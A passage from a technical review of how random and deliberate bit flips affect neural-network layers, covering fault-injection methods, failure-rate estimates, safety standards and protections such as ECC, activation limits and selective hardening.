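A flip in the convolutional layer is 100 times as likely to do harm, but the fully connected layer causes 16 times as many failures because it is more exposed to flips. Halving the convolutional layer's sensitivity would therefore lower the total by only 3%. If a million cars each ran this network for 400 hours a year, these two layers would cause about one failure a year across the fleet.

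The real figures could be much worse. Hong and colleagues estimated that at least one in 76 random bit flips badly damages a floating-point VGG16, which has about three quarters of its weights in its first fully connected layer. At that rate, AlexNet's first fully connected layer alone would cause about 326 failures per billion hours (FIT).

The raw fault rate is also uncertain. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, quote a ground-level rate for on-chip memory that works out at about 4,800 FIT per megabit, over 230 times the rate in the table. The choice of rate does not affect a comparison of two networks on the same memory, because it scales every layer equally, but it can easily determine whether either network meets a fixed limit.

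The SDC probability can also mislead when the fault is in a weight. Most experiments average over both faults and images, so an SDC probability of 1% could mean that one flip in 100 ruins nearly every prediction and the other 99 do nothing, or that every flip changes one prediction in 100. A wrong weight stays in memory for many images, so in the second case almost every flip eventually causes a wrong prediction, and the first layer's failure rate is 15 FIT instead of 0.15. For stored weights, the formula should use the share of flips that cause at least one unacceptable error before the device reloads the weights.

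The first case seems closer to the truth for convolutional networks. *Sensitivity of Feedforward Neural Networks to Harsh Computing Environments* (2018) reports experiments at Virginia Tech in which memory errors either left a convolutional network's performance unaffected or reduced it to random guessing.

### How many faults to inject

For a memory with billions of bits, the sample-size formula described earlier reduces to

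n = t² × p × (1 − p) / e²

At 95% confidence, the critical value t is 1.96. The failure probability p isn't known in advance, so the cautious choice is 0.5, which gives the largest sample. A margin of error e of one percentage point then requires a sample of 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 9,604 faults, whether the network has ten million weights or a billion.

If an experimenter draws those 9,604 faults at random from all 61.1 million weights of AlexNet, about 5,900 land in the first fully connected layer and fewer than four in the first convolutional layer. That is too few to judge the convolutional layer, as with the stem of ResNet-20. Sampling each of AlexNet's eight layers separately takes about 77,000 faults.

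Even 9,604 injections may not be enough for the failure-rate formula, because a margin of one percentage point is wide when the SDC probability itself is 0.01%. At that probability, 9,604 injections would produce about one failure on average, with a 38% chance of none. If none occur, the SDC probability could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence, which would put the fully connected layer in the table at 7.7 FIT. Measuring 0.01% to within a fifth of its value takes about 960,000 injections, so the big layers that look safest in a profile need the most testing.

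### Two faster methods

TreeFI, the method by Bires and colleagues that groups values by how they react to a flip, gives each group, or interval, a risk score r between 0 and 1. The score rises with the size of the change that the flip causes, relative to the largest normal value in the layer. The number of injections in an interval is proportional to

W × √(r × (1 − r))

where W is the share of the layer's values that fall in the interval. The square root is largest at r = 0.5, where the outcome is hardest to guess, and close to zero where a flip is almost certainly harmless or almost certainly ruinous.

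The final estimate weights each interval's failure rate by W, the share of the layer's values in that interval. Suppose a flip is harmless for 90% of a layer's values and changes the prediction 40% of the time for the other 10%. The layer's failure rate is then 0.1 × 40% = 4%, even if half of the injections went into the smaller group.

Bires and colleagues checked TreeFI on activations in ResNet8, a network small enough for them to inject all 9.4 million possible faults. TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, compared with 740,354 injections and more than seven hours for an established sampling method. Both TreeFI and the exhaustive test found that the first three layers were the most vulnerable, and TreeFI's errors were smaller than the established method's.

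There was no exhaustive test of weights to compare with. In three networks, one of them a transformer, TreeFI's estimates differed from those of two established methods by at most 0.044 percentage points. That is close enough for ranking layers, although the largest difference is still about four times the 0.01% in the example above.

The method's weak point is its risk score, which is guessed before any fault has reached the output. If the score is overconfident, the method tests some important intervals too little. Of the 88 settings that Bires and colleagues tried, 28 missed the one-point target for at least one combination of layer and bit, mostly because the score separated risky from safe intervals too sharply.

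Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues (2024), in *DeepVigor+*, avoid most injections altogether. For each filter, their method

1. estimates the errors that single bit flips in the weights would cause in the filter's output, rounded to powers of two;
2. searches for the smallest positive and the smallest negative error in that output that change the prediction;
3. calculates what share of the errors from step 1 lie beyond those two thresholds.

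The result is the filter's vulnerability factor, an estimate of its probability of silent data corruption (SDC). A filter with 4,608 weights of 32 bits has 147,456 possible single-bit flips, and a single search covers them all. The method then averages the filters' vulnerability factors to get a score for the layer.

By sampling 10% of the filters, DeepVigor+ analysed the weights and activations of six networks in 9 to 46 minutes each on one graphics processor. Analysing the largest, ResNet-34, without sampling took 18.5 days. The sampled version ran between 15 and 27 times fewer simulations than the best statistical method. It rated the first layers of ResNet-18 more vulnerable than the later ones, whether the network was trained on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) or ImageNet.

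Ahmadilivani and colleagues report an average error of 0.82 to 0.98 percentage points, depending on the network, which is large relative to their whole-network scores of 1.19% to 2.76%. Part of the error probably raises all the scores, because the method counts every very large deviation as harmful and some are not. The order of the layers may therefore be more trustworthy than the scores themselves. I would be wary of using those scores in a failure-rate formula. The published method also covers only convolutional layers and 32-bit floating point.

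### Comparing whole networks

Among the six networks that Ahmadilivani and colleagues compared, VGG-16 had the lowest score (1.19%) and MobileNetV2 the highest (2.76%). The score, which they describe as the probability of a wrong prediction after a fault, gives every layer the same weight regardless of size. For the two AlexNet layers in the example, such an average would be 0.5%, but only 0.011% of random flips would change a prediction.

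Counting the bits can also reverse the networks' ranking. The convolutional layers of this VGG-16 hold 471 million weight bits, and those of MobileNetV2 hold 74 million. If the scores are roughly right for weights, VGG-16 would fail about 2.7 times as often on the same memory, even though any single bit flip is less likely to make it fail.

In the Virginia Tech experiments, VGG16 was also less robust to flipped parameter bits than ResNet50 and InceptionV3. *Sensitivity of Feedforward Neural Networks to Harsh Computing Environments* suggests batch normalisation or shortcut connections as the reason. Batch normalisation is a doubtful explanation because its fixed scaling can't limit a huge value. The number of parameters may matter more. VGG16 has about 138 million, over five times as many as either of the others, so at an equal error rate per bit it would receive over five times as many flips.

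The thesis found that larger filters were more robust, as expected from the argument about layer size. It also found that deeper fully connected networks were more robust than shallow ones, but Bacellar and colleagues found the opposite. The thesis concludes from estimated neutron error rates that ResNet50 and InceptionV3 could work in low Earth orbit on commercial memory if software corrects errors. It doesn't show that they would work without that correction.

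Li and colleagues compared networks on a single simulated chip, the Eyeriss accelerator, using one number format throughout. The chip's buffers had a combined failure rate of about 3 FIT when it ran AlexNet and 157 FIT when it ran ConvNet, a five-layer CIFAR-10 classifier. They attribute the difference to depth. ConvNet also lacks AlexNet's normalisation layers and solves a different task, so depth is only one of several possible causes.

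The published AlexNet rate of 3.00 FIT may be too low. The 1,344 filter buffers, at the published 3.52 kilobytes each, hold about 37 megabits. With a raw rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit and an SDC probability of 3.17%, they should cause 24 FIT. The published rate would be correct if the buffers were an eighth of that size.

Smaller design choices, such as the activation function, also matter. In *A Framework for Developing Robust Machine Learning Models in Harsh Environments*, Dennis and Pope trained versions of a small network that spots ships in satellite images. They then flipped seven different bits in each of its 7,634 parameters and also simulated faults in several parameters at once. The first and last layers were the most sensitive. With dropout, accuracy fell by an average of 2.4 points for ReLU and 1.0 point for an activation function they designed, which is zero for negative inputs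 and falls back towards zero for very large ones. These averages overstate the harm from a random flip, because the top exponent bit was one of only seven bits tested, out of 32 in each parameter.

Dennis and Pope tried the same idea on AlexNet with 160 flips of the top exponent bit. With ReLU, accuracy fell from about 72% without faults to an average of 31% after a flip. With a version of the new function, it fell from about 74% to 66%. They call this far from a thorough experiment, but the gap is large, and the obvious cause is that the function turns enormous values into zeros.

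### Why the deployed version needs its own test

Engineers rarely deploy a network as they trained it. They prune it, store its weights in fewer bits and merge some of its layers, and each step can change how sensitive each layer is to corrupted parameters.

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues studied a U-Net, a network that here labels every pixel in images of road scenes. Its encoder shrinks the feature maps and its decoder enlarges them, with skip connections from the encoder to the decoder. They injected 155,000 single-bit flips, spread evenly over 100 sets of parameters and limited to the sign bit, the exponent and the top three fraction bits. Faults did more harm in encoder weights than in decoder weights. The middle layers, which are the deepest part of the encoder and the start of the decoder, contributed almost nothing to the output, and most faults there had little effect.

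They then pruned 99% of the parameters with almost no loss of accuracy. The pruned network was more sensitive to a flip, and the error rate rose most in the layers that had lost the most filters. The removed filters contained very small weights, so flips in them were often harmless. After pruning, a flip nearly always hits a weight the network uses.

The pruned network has a hundredth of the bits, so it receives a hundredth of the bit flips per hour of operation. It is less safe per hour only if each flip is more than a hundred times as likely to cause silent data corruption (SDC) as in the original network, which is impossible if the original probability was above 1%.

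Merging layers had a less predictable effect. The most sensitive parameters of the U-Net were the learned scales in its batch-normalisation layers. Many were between 1 and 2, where flipping the top exponent bit produces a "not a number" value that spreads through the network. Engineers commonly fold these scales into the preceding convolution to save time. Folding removed the most dangerous parameters but enlarged the biases. In the first convolutional layer, all 32 biases were between −1 and 1 before folding, and 17 were outside that range afterwards. Flips in the biases then caused more errors, which a profile of the unfolded network would not have shown.

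In *Reliability Analysis of Compressed CNNs*, Ribes, Malek and colleagues compared several compressed versions of the same networks, including a small four-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with 8-bit weights. The table shows the average accuracy lost after one random bit flip in a layer's weights.

| Layer | 8-bit | 8-bit and pruned | 8-bit, pruned and clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.4 points | 4.7 points | 4.7 points |
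| Second convolution | 7.3 points | 14.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Third convolution | 7.3 points | 13.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Fully connected | 10.4 points | 40.5 points | 3.4 points |

In the clustered version, the device stores a short list of shared values for each layer, and each weight is a pointer to one of them. A bit flip in a pointer selects another value from the list, so the weight can't leave its normal range. With clustering, the most sensitive layer was the second convolution instead of the last layer. The list was assumed to be safe from faults, although a flip there would change every weight that uses the affected value.

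The sizes of these losses are hard to believe. Hector and colleagues typically needed dozens of carefully chosen flips to ruin an 8-bit network, yet here a single random flip caused an average loss of up to 40 points. Ribes and colleagues did not investigate the causes. They also found that one flip in the uncompressed 32-bit networks caused almost no loss, which differs from the results of most other experiments. The changes in ranking between versions are more useful than the sizes of the losses, but even those changes might not recur in other networks.

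Pruning doesn't always raise sensitivity. In the weight-zeroing test from *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, a digit classifier's average accuracy was 70% unpruned, 94% after pruning 40% of the weights, and 72% after pruning 80%. The runs varied so much that these differences may be due to chance. Zeroing a weight is also one of the mildest faults, so the test provides little evidence about exponent flips. The paper showed more clearly that training against manipulated images made the unpruned network less tolerant of faults, which is another reason to repeat the test after any retraining.

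### What the standards ask

Li and colleagues measure their chip against a limit of 10 FIT, which they attribute to ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, though in one place they cite a 2016 conference keynote for it. The standard's 2018 edition does set a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or 10 FIT, for the most demanding of its four safety levels, and 100 FIT for the next two. But they are wrong to apply it to their chip alone, because the target covers all random hardware failures that violate a safety goal, such as braking for an obstacle, anywhere in the system responsible for that goal. Sensors, power supplies and other chips all use up part of the 10 FIT, so the share left for a network's weights is much smaller.

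A layer profile can also help check a design against a second ISO 26262 target. At the standard's most demanding level, at least 99% of the failure rate of the safety-related hardware must come from faults that do not directly violate the safety goal, either because they are harmless or because a safety mechanism catches them. Flips that the network masks can count as harmless. If one flip in 76 does serious damage, as estimated for VGG16, then 98.7% are harmless, and an unprotected weight memory considered on its own would narrowly miss the target.

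Both targets refer to hardware and safety goals, and neither requires an analysis by layer. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, covers random hardware errors. ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, deals with AI and functional safety more generally, but as a technical report it imposes no requirements. Aviation rules for large aeroplanes also start from the whole system. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, and each catastrophic failure condition may have a probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour, which is 1 FIT. A layer profile can help estimate how much a network's weights contribute to the system's total failure rate.

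### What a good profile leaves out

A network can have a reassuring sensitivity profile and still run on a chip that fails too often. Li and colleagues left control logic, the main processor and main memory out of their failure-rate calculations. No choice of network would remove the control-signal failures that He and colleagues found.

Nearly all the profiles also assume one flipped bit at a time. Ahmadilivani and colleagues defend this by citing an electronic testing textbook's claim that single-bit faults cover most multiple-bit ones. But in circuit testing, coverage means the share of faults that a test detects, not how often they change a prediction. The single-bit assumption also excludes the block errors that Matana Luza and colleagues saw under a neutron beam. Dennis and Pope dropped from their simulations faults that hit a whole line of parameters, because the damage was too severe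 for them to compare designs.

The failure-rate formula doesn't apply to attackers, because they choose which bit to flip. A single chosen sign flip destroyed ShuffleNetV2's accuracy, yet it would barely change an average over random flips.

Finally, an SDC probability counts all wrong predictions equally. The last layer of the U-Net has one bias for each of six classes. As with a classifier weight, a flip in the top exponent bit makes the network assign either every pixel or no pixels to that class, depending on the sign of the bias. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues calculated that the six possible flips change between 0% and 84% of the pixels, with an average of 37%. One of the flips that erases a class changes only 4% of the pixels. Measured by pixels changed, it is among the mildest faults in the layer, but it could be the most dangerous if the missing class were pedestrians.

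## Using layer sensitivity to decide what to protect

If a network's estimated failure rate is too high, engineers can protect the parts where a flipped bit does the most harm. Protection takes extra memory, chip area, time or energy, and usually takes more as it covers more bits, so it makes sense to start with those parts.

Harm per bit sets the order in which to protect layers, so in the previous section's AlexNet example the engineer would start with the first convolutional layer. Exposure determines how many layers need protection. Protecting all of the convolutional layer removes only 6% of the failures that it and the first fully connected layer cause together, and any target below 2.5 FIT requires some protection for the fully connected layer too.

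### Error-correcting codes for all weights or some

An error-correcting code (ECC) adds check bits to each stored word. Each check bit records whether a group of the word's bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When one bit flips, the memory locates it from the groups that no longer match their check bits and flips it back. An 8-bit word needs four check bits, a 16-bit word five and a 32-bit word six. One more check bit lets the code detect, but not locate, two flips in the same word.

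Engineers can apply such a code to every weight without measuring any layer. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* tests this on a LeNet with 16-bit weights. At one flip per 1,000 bits, about 1,290 weight bits were wrong, and median accuracy without protection was 9.8%, no better than guessing. The code raised it to 66.5%. Almost all the remaining damage must come from weights with two flipped bits, and by calculation there are only 10 to 20 of them. When the method also set those weights to zero, accuracy returned to its fault-free level of 98.9%. Zero is a fairly safe substitute because trained weights cluster around it.

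The code added 47% to the hardware, and the zeroing step another 0.5%. Even with both, accuracy was only 14% at one flip per 100 bits. The abstract reports a large improvement at one flip per 10 bits, but in a test that allowed at most two flips per weight. Without that cap, a 16-bit weight would receive 1.6 flips on average and often three or more, which the code can't handle reliably.

In 2023, Traiola, Kritikakou and Sentieys, in *A machine-learning-guided framework for fault-tolerant DNNs*, reduced the cost by protecting only the weights that need it. Their method has three steps:

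1. Flip random bits in each layer and record the lost accuracy. For ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this took about 2.1 million injections per number format.
2. Train a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether a flip in any untested bit would cost more accuracy than the user tolerates. Its inputs are the weight's sign, the bit's position, the layer, and the feature map and filter channel that the fault affects.
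3. Add check bits to every weight that contains a critical bit, and store a map with one bit per weight to record which weights have them.

The table shows the extra memory for ResNet-18, as a share of the memory its weights occupy, when the user tolerates a loss of 0.5%.

| Number format | ECC on every weight | ECC on critical weights | Map | Total for selective ECC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 18.75% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 16.6% |
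| 32-bit fixed point | 18.75% | 1.7% | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| 16-bit fixed point | 31.25% | 2.7% | 6.25% | 8.9% |
| 8-bit fixed point | 50% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 15.0% |

Selective protection saved 70% to 74% of the extra memory in the fixed-point formats, and up to 79% in LeNet-5, but only 11% in the floating-point ResNet-18. About 72% of that network's weights contained at least one critical bit, so most of them needed protection. The worst floating-point flips have a simpler remedy. The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2, so if all the weights are that small, the device can force this bit to 0 whenever it reads a weight, without storing anything extra.

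The savings also depend on the baseline code. Traiola and colleagues compare their method with a code that treats each weight as a separate word. If the memory groups eight 8-bit weights into a 64-bit word, seven check bits can correct one flip anywhere in the group. Protecting every weight this way takes 10.9% more memory, which is less than selective ECC needs for 8-bit or floating-point weights but more than it needs for 16-bit and 32-bit fixed-point weights. The code for the larger word can correct only one flip in 64 bits instead of one in eight, but this rarely matters when flips are scarce and independent.

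Prediction errors can leave critical bits unprotected. In the 8-bit ResNet-18, an ordinary random forest missed about one critical bit in nine. A version that weights the rare critical bits more heavily in training missed about one in 100, but wrongly marked nearly 3% of all bits as critical. These false positives are safer than missed bits because they only waste memory.

Protecting whole layers would remove the need for the map. Each layer's weights can occupy one continuous block of memory, so the device needs only the start and end addresses of the protected layers. But the check bits then also cover the harmless weights in those layers.

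### Limits on activation values

A code repairs a weight before the network uses it. A limit on activations leaves the wrong weight in place and blocks the enormous values it produces. Hoang and colleagues replace ReLU with a clipped version that has a threshold T:

f(x) = x if 0 ≤ x ≤ T, and 0 otherwise

To choose T for a layer, they record the largest activation the layer produces on a small set of validation images. They then try four evenly spaced thresholds from zero to that maximum. For each threshold, they inject faults at a range of rates and calculate the area under the curve of accuracy against fault rate. They continue the search around the best threshold with smaller steps. In their tests, the best value was always below the recorded maximum, so it is worth discarding a few correct activations to remove more wrong ones.

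At one flip per two million bits, clipping raised the average accuracy of an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 from 51.2% to 69.4%, compared with 72.8% without faults. In VGG-16, it added about 69 percentage points at one flip per 100,000 bits. The method doesn't require retraining or access to the training data, which a company that buys a trained network may not have.

Geissler and colleagues compared several ways of treating values above the limit. They set each limit to the largest activation that 143,000 ImageNet training images produced at that point in the network. They also checked that test images never produced activations above these limits when there were no faults, so the limits did not change fault-free accuracy. The limits ranged from 1 to 45 in ResNet-50 and from 20 to 360 in VGG-16, so one limit for a whole network would be far too loose for some layers.

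They then injected ten faults into the sign and exponent bits of the weights. Without protection, these faults turned at least half of the correct predictions into wrong ones. Setting activations above the limit to zero reduced that share to about 1% or less in ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet. Lowering them to the limit worked much less well, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet. A likely reason is that one huge weight can push most of a feature map over the limit, and lowering the values still leaves the map full of strong false signals, while zeroing them only removes the map.

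Two other methods also worked well for weight faults. One estimates the original value from the size of the error, and the other fills the gaps with the average of the undamaged feature maps. Both need more computation than zeroing. Geissler and colleagues rank the methods by complexity but don't give running times, because these depended too much on the software library.

None of the methods solved the problem of infinities and "not a number" values in the two older networks. With ten weight faults, 22% of VGG-16's runs and 26% of AlexNet's still ended in such an error, which is too often for a vehicle to switch to a fallback each time.

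Geissler and colleagues also studied dangerous errors, using a ResNet-50 that sorts traffic-camera images into 11 classes. They counted an error as critical if it replaced a road user with a less vulnerable one or with background. The most common critical error after weight faults was labelling a pedestrian as a car, and zeroing prevented over 99% of these cases. Critical errors fell at least roughly in line with errors overall, so the limits prevented dangerous errors as well as harmless ones.

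Activation limits need a value for each layer but no ranking of layers, though adding them can make an existing ranking outdated. A limit usually misses a weight that changes from 0.05 to −0.05, because the resulting activations stay within the normal range. Once limits have removed most of the damage from exponent flips, most of the remaining damage comes from sign flips and other moderate errors, which may be worst in different layers. An engineer who plans to use both limits and ECC should therefore add the limits before measuring layer sensitivity.

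### Detectors and hardened latches

Li and colleagues use activation ranges to detect faults. Their detector takes each layer's normal range from fault-free runs and widens it by 10% to reduce false alarms. The main processor checks each layer's values in the buffer while the accelerator computes the next layer, so the check adds little delay.

Their introduction gives a precision of 97.84% and a recall of 92.08% for selected networks and number formats. In their full evaluation, which covered 180,000 injected faults, precision averages 90.21% and recall 92.5%. Recall is the share of prediction-changing faults that the detector catches. They define precision unusually, as one minus the share of all injected faults that were harmless but flagged.

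Suppose 10 of 1,000 faults change the prediction, and the detector flags nine of those 10 and 98 of the harmless ones. By their definition, the precision is 90.2%, although only 8% of the alarms are for faults that change the prediction. Geissler and colleagues use the standard definition, the share of alarms that are justified, and report at least 99.7% for single weight faults, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

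Li and colleagues calculated that the detector would reduce the Eyeriss accelerator's failure rate from 8.55 to 0.35 FIT with 32-bit floating point, and from 2.63 to 0.79 FIT with 16-bit. They did not test it on ConvNet or on two fixed-point formats, because faults there rarely produce values outside the normal range. The detector does not correct the faults it finds, and running the image again helps only if the fault was in an activation rather than a weight.

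Their other protection is for the latches in the arithmetic circuits. They consider three designs that resist particle strikes:

| Latch design | Latch area, relative to an ordinary latch | Reduction in failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strike suppression | 1.15 | 6.3-fold |
| Redundant node | 2 | 37-fold |
| Triplicated | 3.5 | 1,000,000-fold |

Triplicating every latch would add 250% to the latch area. Li and colleagues instead give the strongest designs to the latches that hold the bits where errors do the most harm, such as the high exponent bits, and smaller designs or no protection to the rest. In AlexNet, this reduces the latches' failure rate 100-fold while adding about 20% to the latch area in 16-bit floating point and about 25% in a 16-bit fixed-point format. The whole chip grows by a much smaller percentage, since latches are only part of it.

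A ranking of layers is little help in choosing which latches to harden, because the same circuits compute one layer after another. Sensitivity by bit position is the relevant measure here. Hardened latches also don't protect weights stored in memory, so they become worthwhile mainly after ECC or another method has protected the larger buffers.

### Training with injected faults

Training can also make a network depend less on any one of its parts. In *FAT*, Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues (2020) considered a permanent fault in one of a chip's processing units, which makes every value in a feature map stick at the same number. They tested classifiers with one- or two-bit weights by breaking each feature map in turn and recording the worst accuracy.

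One training method replaces random feature maps with wrong values in one layer at a time, switching layers between passes through the training images. In a one-bit CIFAR-10 network, this raised the worst accuracy with faults from 50.8% to 81.3%. Fault-free accuracy rose slightly, from 84.6% to 85.1%, and training took no more passes than usual. In an ImageNet network, the worst accuracy with faults rose from 22.8% to 49.9%, close to the fault-free accuracy of 54.2%.

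Training with faults does not need a layer profile, but it can greatly reduce the amount of hardware that needs protection later. In Zahid and colleagues' two-bit network, keeping the error at or below 13.84% with any single broken feature map would require triplicating the hardware for 278 feature maps after ordinary training, but for only two after training with faults.

The faults injected during training have to resemble the real ones. Dropout applied to whole feature maps protected against a stuck map about as well as training on that specific fault, although dropout only sets values to zero. It did worse when the fault affected one position across all the maps. For that fault, in a network with one-bit weights and two-bit activations, the worst accuracy was 82.5% with dropout and 86.6% with training on the fault itself.

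The faults in these networks were stuck feature maps rather than flipped weight bits, but the training by Stutz and colleagues described earlier suggests that the approach can work for weights too. It requires the training data and a full training run, which rules it out for many networks already in use.

### Moving layers to another chip

Debnath and colleagues use their layer ranking to divide a network between two accelerators, Eyeriss and SIMBA. Their method, RAPID-DNN, adds no check bits or spare circuits. It works as follows:

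1. Measure each layer's sensitivity and mark the two or three worst layers as critical.
2. Estimate how long each layer takes and how much energy it uses on each accelerator.
3. Generate random assignments of layers to accelerators. Each accelerator may run at most three separate stretches of consecutive layers, which limits how often data has to move between them.
4. Score each assignment by its total time, its total energy and the accuracy it loses to injected faults. The fault trials test each critical layer separately and the remaining layers together.
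5. Combine and randomly alter assignments for 60 generations, keeping those that no other assignment beats on all three scores.
6. From the final set, choose the assignment that loses the least accuracy while adding at most 15% to the time and 50% to the energy.

The table compares the new method with CNNParted, an existing method that considers only time and energy, and with a version of the new method that treats all layers as equally sensitive. In the main test, each weight or activation had a 10% chance of having one random bit flipped. The table shows average accuracy over 50 trials on 512 images.

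| Network | No faults | Time and energy only | Reliability added, layers treated as equal | Reliability added, measured ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.1% | 13.5% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| SqueezeNet | 67.4% | 23.6% | 36.0% | 42.1% |
| ResNet18 | 85.2% | 64.0% | 78.2% | 79.7% |
| VGG16 | 87.9% | 66.1% | 72.8% | 73.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 84.4% | 70.3% | 71.0% | 74.6% |

The average gain is 9.81 points. Of these, 7.54 come without any layer ranking, and the ranking adds the other 2.27, mostly in SqueezeNet and MobileNetV2. The ranking adds nothing in AlexNet, which at 17% accuracy is still unusable despite taking nearly 10% more time and energy.

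The fault rate in this test is also extreme. At 1%, still far above what natural radiation would cause, the gain over CNNParted was 0.48 to 1.26 points.

Debnath and colleagues report average overheads of 2.38% in time and 3.34% in energy. They calculate these from totals across the five networks, and VGG16, which has a modest overhead, accounts for three quarters of the total time. Weighting each network equally gives averages of 5.5% for time and 4.8% for energy.

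It is also unclear why moving a layer from one accelerator to the other should help. Both use 16-bit fixed-point numbers, and the fault model is the same for any hardware. If a bit is equally likely to flip on either chip, a layer should be equally safe on both. The paper refers to "more fault-resilient accelerator configurations" but does not give the accelerators different fault rates. The idea is sound for a device whose chips differ in reliability, but Debnath and colleagues still need to confirm the size of the gain on physical hardware, which they plan to do.

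### Is it enough to protect the first layers?

The simplest way to use the evidence on depth would be to protect the first layer of every network without measuring each layer's sensitivity. This needs little extra memory. ResNet18's stem has 0.08% of the network's weights, so storing three copies of it and taking a majority vote would add only 0.16% to the memory.

By Debnath and colleagues' ranking, the rule picks the most sensitive layer in ResNet18 and SqueezeNet. In AlexNet, it picks the second most sensitive layer but misses the most sensitive, which is the second convolution. In VGG16, it misses the classifier and the second convolution, and in MobileNetV2 it misses all three of the most sensitive layers. It also fails in the one-bit network that Zahid and colleagues tested, where the worst stuck feature map in the second layer lowered accuracy by 34 points, compared with 5 points for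 the worst in the first layer.

A broader rule would protect the first two convolutions and the classifier. These include the most sensitive layer in four of the five networks whose layers Debnath and colleagues ranked, with MobileNetV2 again the exception. In a 32-bit VGG16, adding six check bits to each weight in those three layers would increase memory by less than 0.6%. In MobileNetV2, the increase would be about 7%, because the classifier holds more than a third of the weights, and the rule would still miss the most sensitive layers.

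These rules are a reasonable minimum, particularly when there is no time to test the network, but they leave most of the large layers unprotected, and most random faults occur in those layers.

### When measuring is worth the cost

For a large network in ordinary external memory, protecting everything is usually simpler. *FKeras* (Weng, Meza and colleagues, 2024) points out that such memory often already has ECC or parity checks. Full ECC also remains valid when engineers retrain, prune or replace the network, while any of these changes can make a layer profile out of date. If the memory lacks ECC, engineers have to weigh the overhead of adding it to 64-bit words, about 11% to 13%, against the thousands or millions of fault injections needed to profile each version of the network.

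Measuring layer sensitivity makes more sense when the weights are on the chip itself and space is scarce. Weng and colleagues describe a chip for the Large Hadron Collider, where the radiation is about 1,000 times as strong as in space. The chip has to compress each new set of detector readings in 25 nanoseconds and has an area of only four square millimetres. Its network has two layers and about 2,000 weights of six bits each. The designers store three copies of every weight, which triples the area the weights need.

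With so few weights, ranking individual bits instead of layers is feasible. *FKeras* ranks the top bits of all the weights by the curvature of the loss, which also predicts the damage from a sign flip, then does the same for the next bit down, and so on. The designers could then triplicate only the highest-ranked bits. If a tenth of the bits needed it, the overhead would fall from 200% to 20%. Calculating curvature is also much faster than injecting every fault, although it gives only an estimate.

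Full ECC can also add high overhead in an accelerator's small buffers. Li and colleagues note that these buffers deliver only a few bits at a time, so each short word needs its own check bits. Selective protection is worthwhile there, as is a low-overhead alternative such as their detector.

The 32-bit biases and scaling factors that proved fragile in quantised networks are worth protecting regardless of layer sensitivity. They make up such a small share of a large network that ECC for all of them adds almost no overhead.

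### When the attacker knows what is protected

Unlike random faults, an attacker can adapt to protection. To test how much damage an attacker could still do, Galil and colleagues protected the sign bits ranked as most dangerous by their own search, then attacked the networks with the gradient-guided search described earlier, which could flip up to ten bits. The table shows the average relative loss of accuracy.

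| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |

Protecting about 250 weights in ResNet-50 more than halved the damage from the attack. Galil and colleagues write that protecting 1% of the weights stopped the attack on every model, but MobileNetV2 still lost 44% of its accuracy. The attacker could still find harmful bits among MobileNetV2's remaining weights after the defenders had protected the 30,000 most dangerous ones.

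Two extra copies of 250,000 sign bits take up half a million bits, or 0.06% of a 32-bit ResNet-50. As with selective ECC, recording which weights have copies takes more space than the copies themselves. A list of their positions, at 25 bits each, would add about 0.8%.

However, the test covers only a limited attacker. Someone with lasting access to the memory could make many more than ten flips, and a search that wastes flips on protected bits would make any defence look stronger than it is. In floating point, copying the sign bit also leaves the top exponent bit unprotected.

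An attacker can also exploit a defence's own rules. DeepNcode stores each weight as a longer codeword and corrects small errors by choosing the nearest valid codeword. Galil and colleagues got around it by searching for flips that produce another valid codeword whose weight has the opposite sign, which the decoder accepts as correct. Another defence multiplies the stored weights by a constant and divides by it again before use, which shrinks any error added in between. It has no effect on a sign flip, because −cw divided by c is still −w.

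Protecting only the first layer would also be a poor defence, because the single flip that ruined ShuffleNetV2 was in the second. Against a deliberate attack, protecting every layer is clearly better than protecting only selected ones, provided that the protection can also detect several flips in the same word. One option is to store a cryptographic checksum of all the weights and reload them from a trusted copy whenever the checksum no longer matches. This doesn't depend on knowing which layer is weakest, but the network can still use a corrupted weight between checks.
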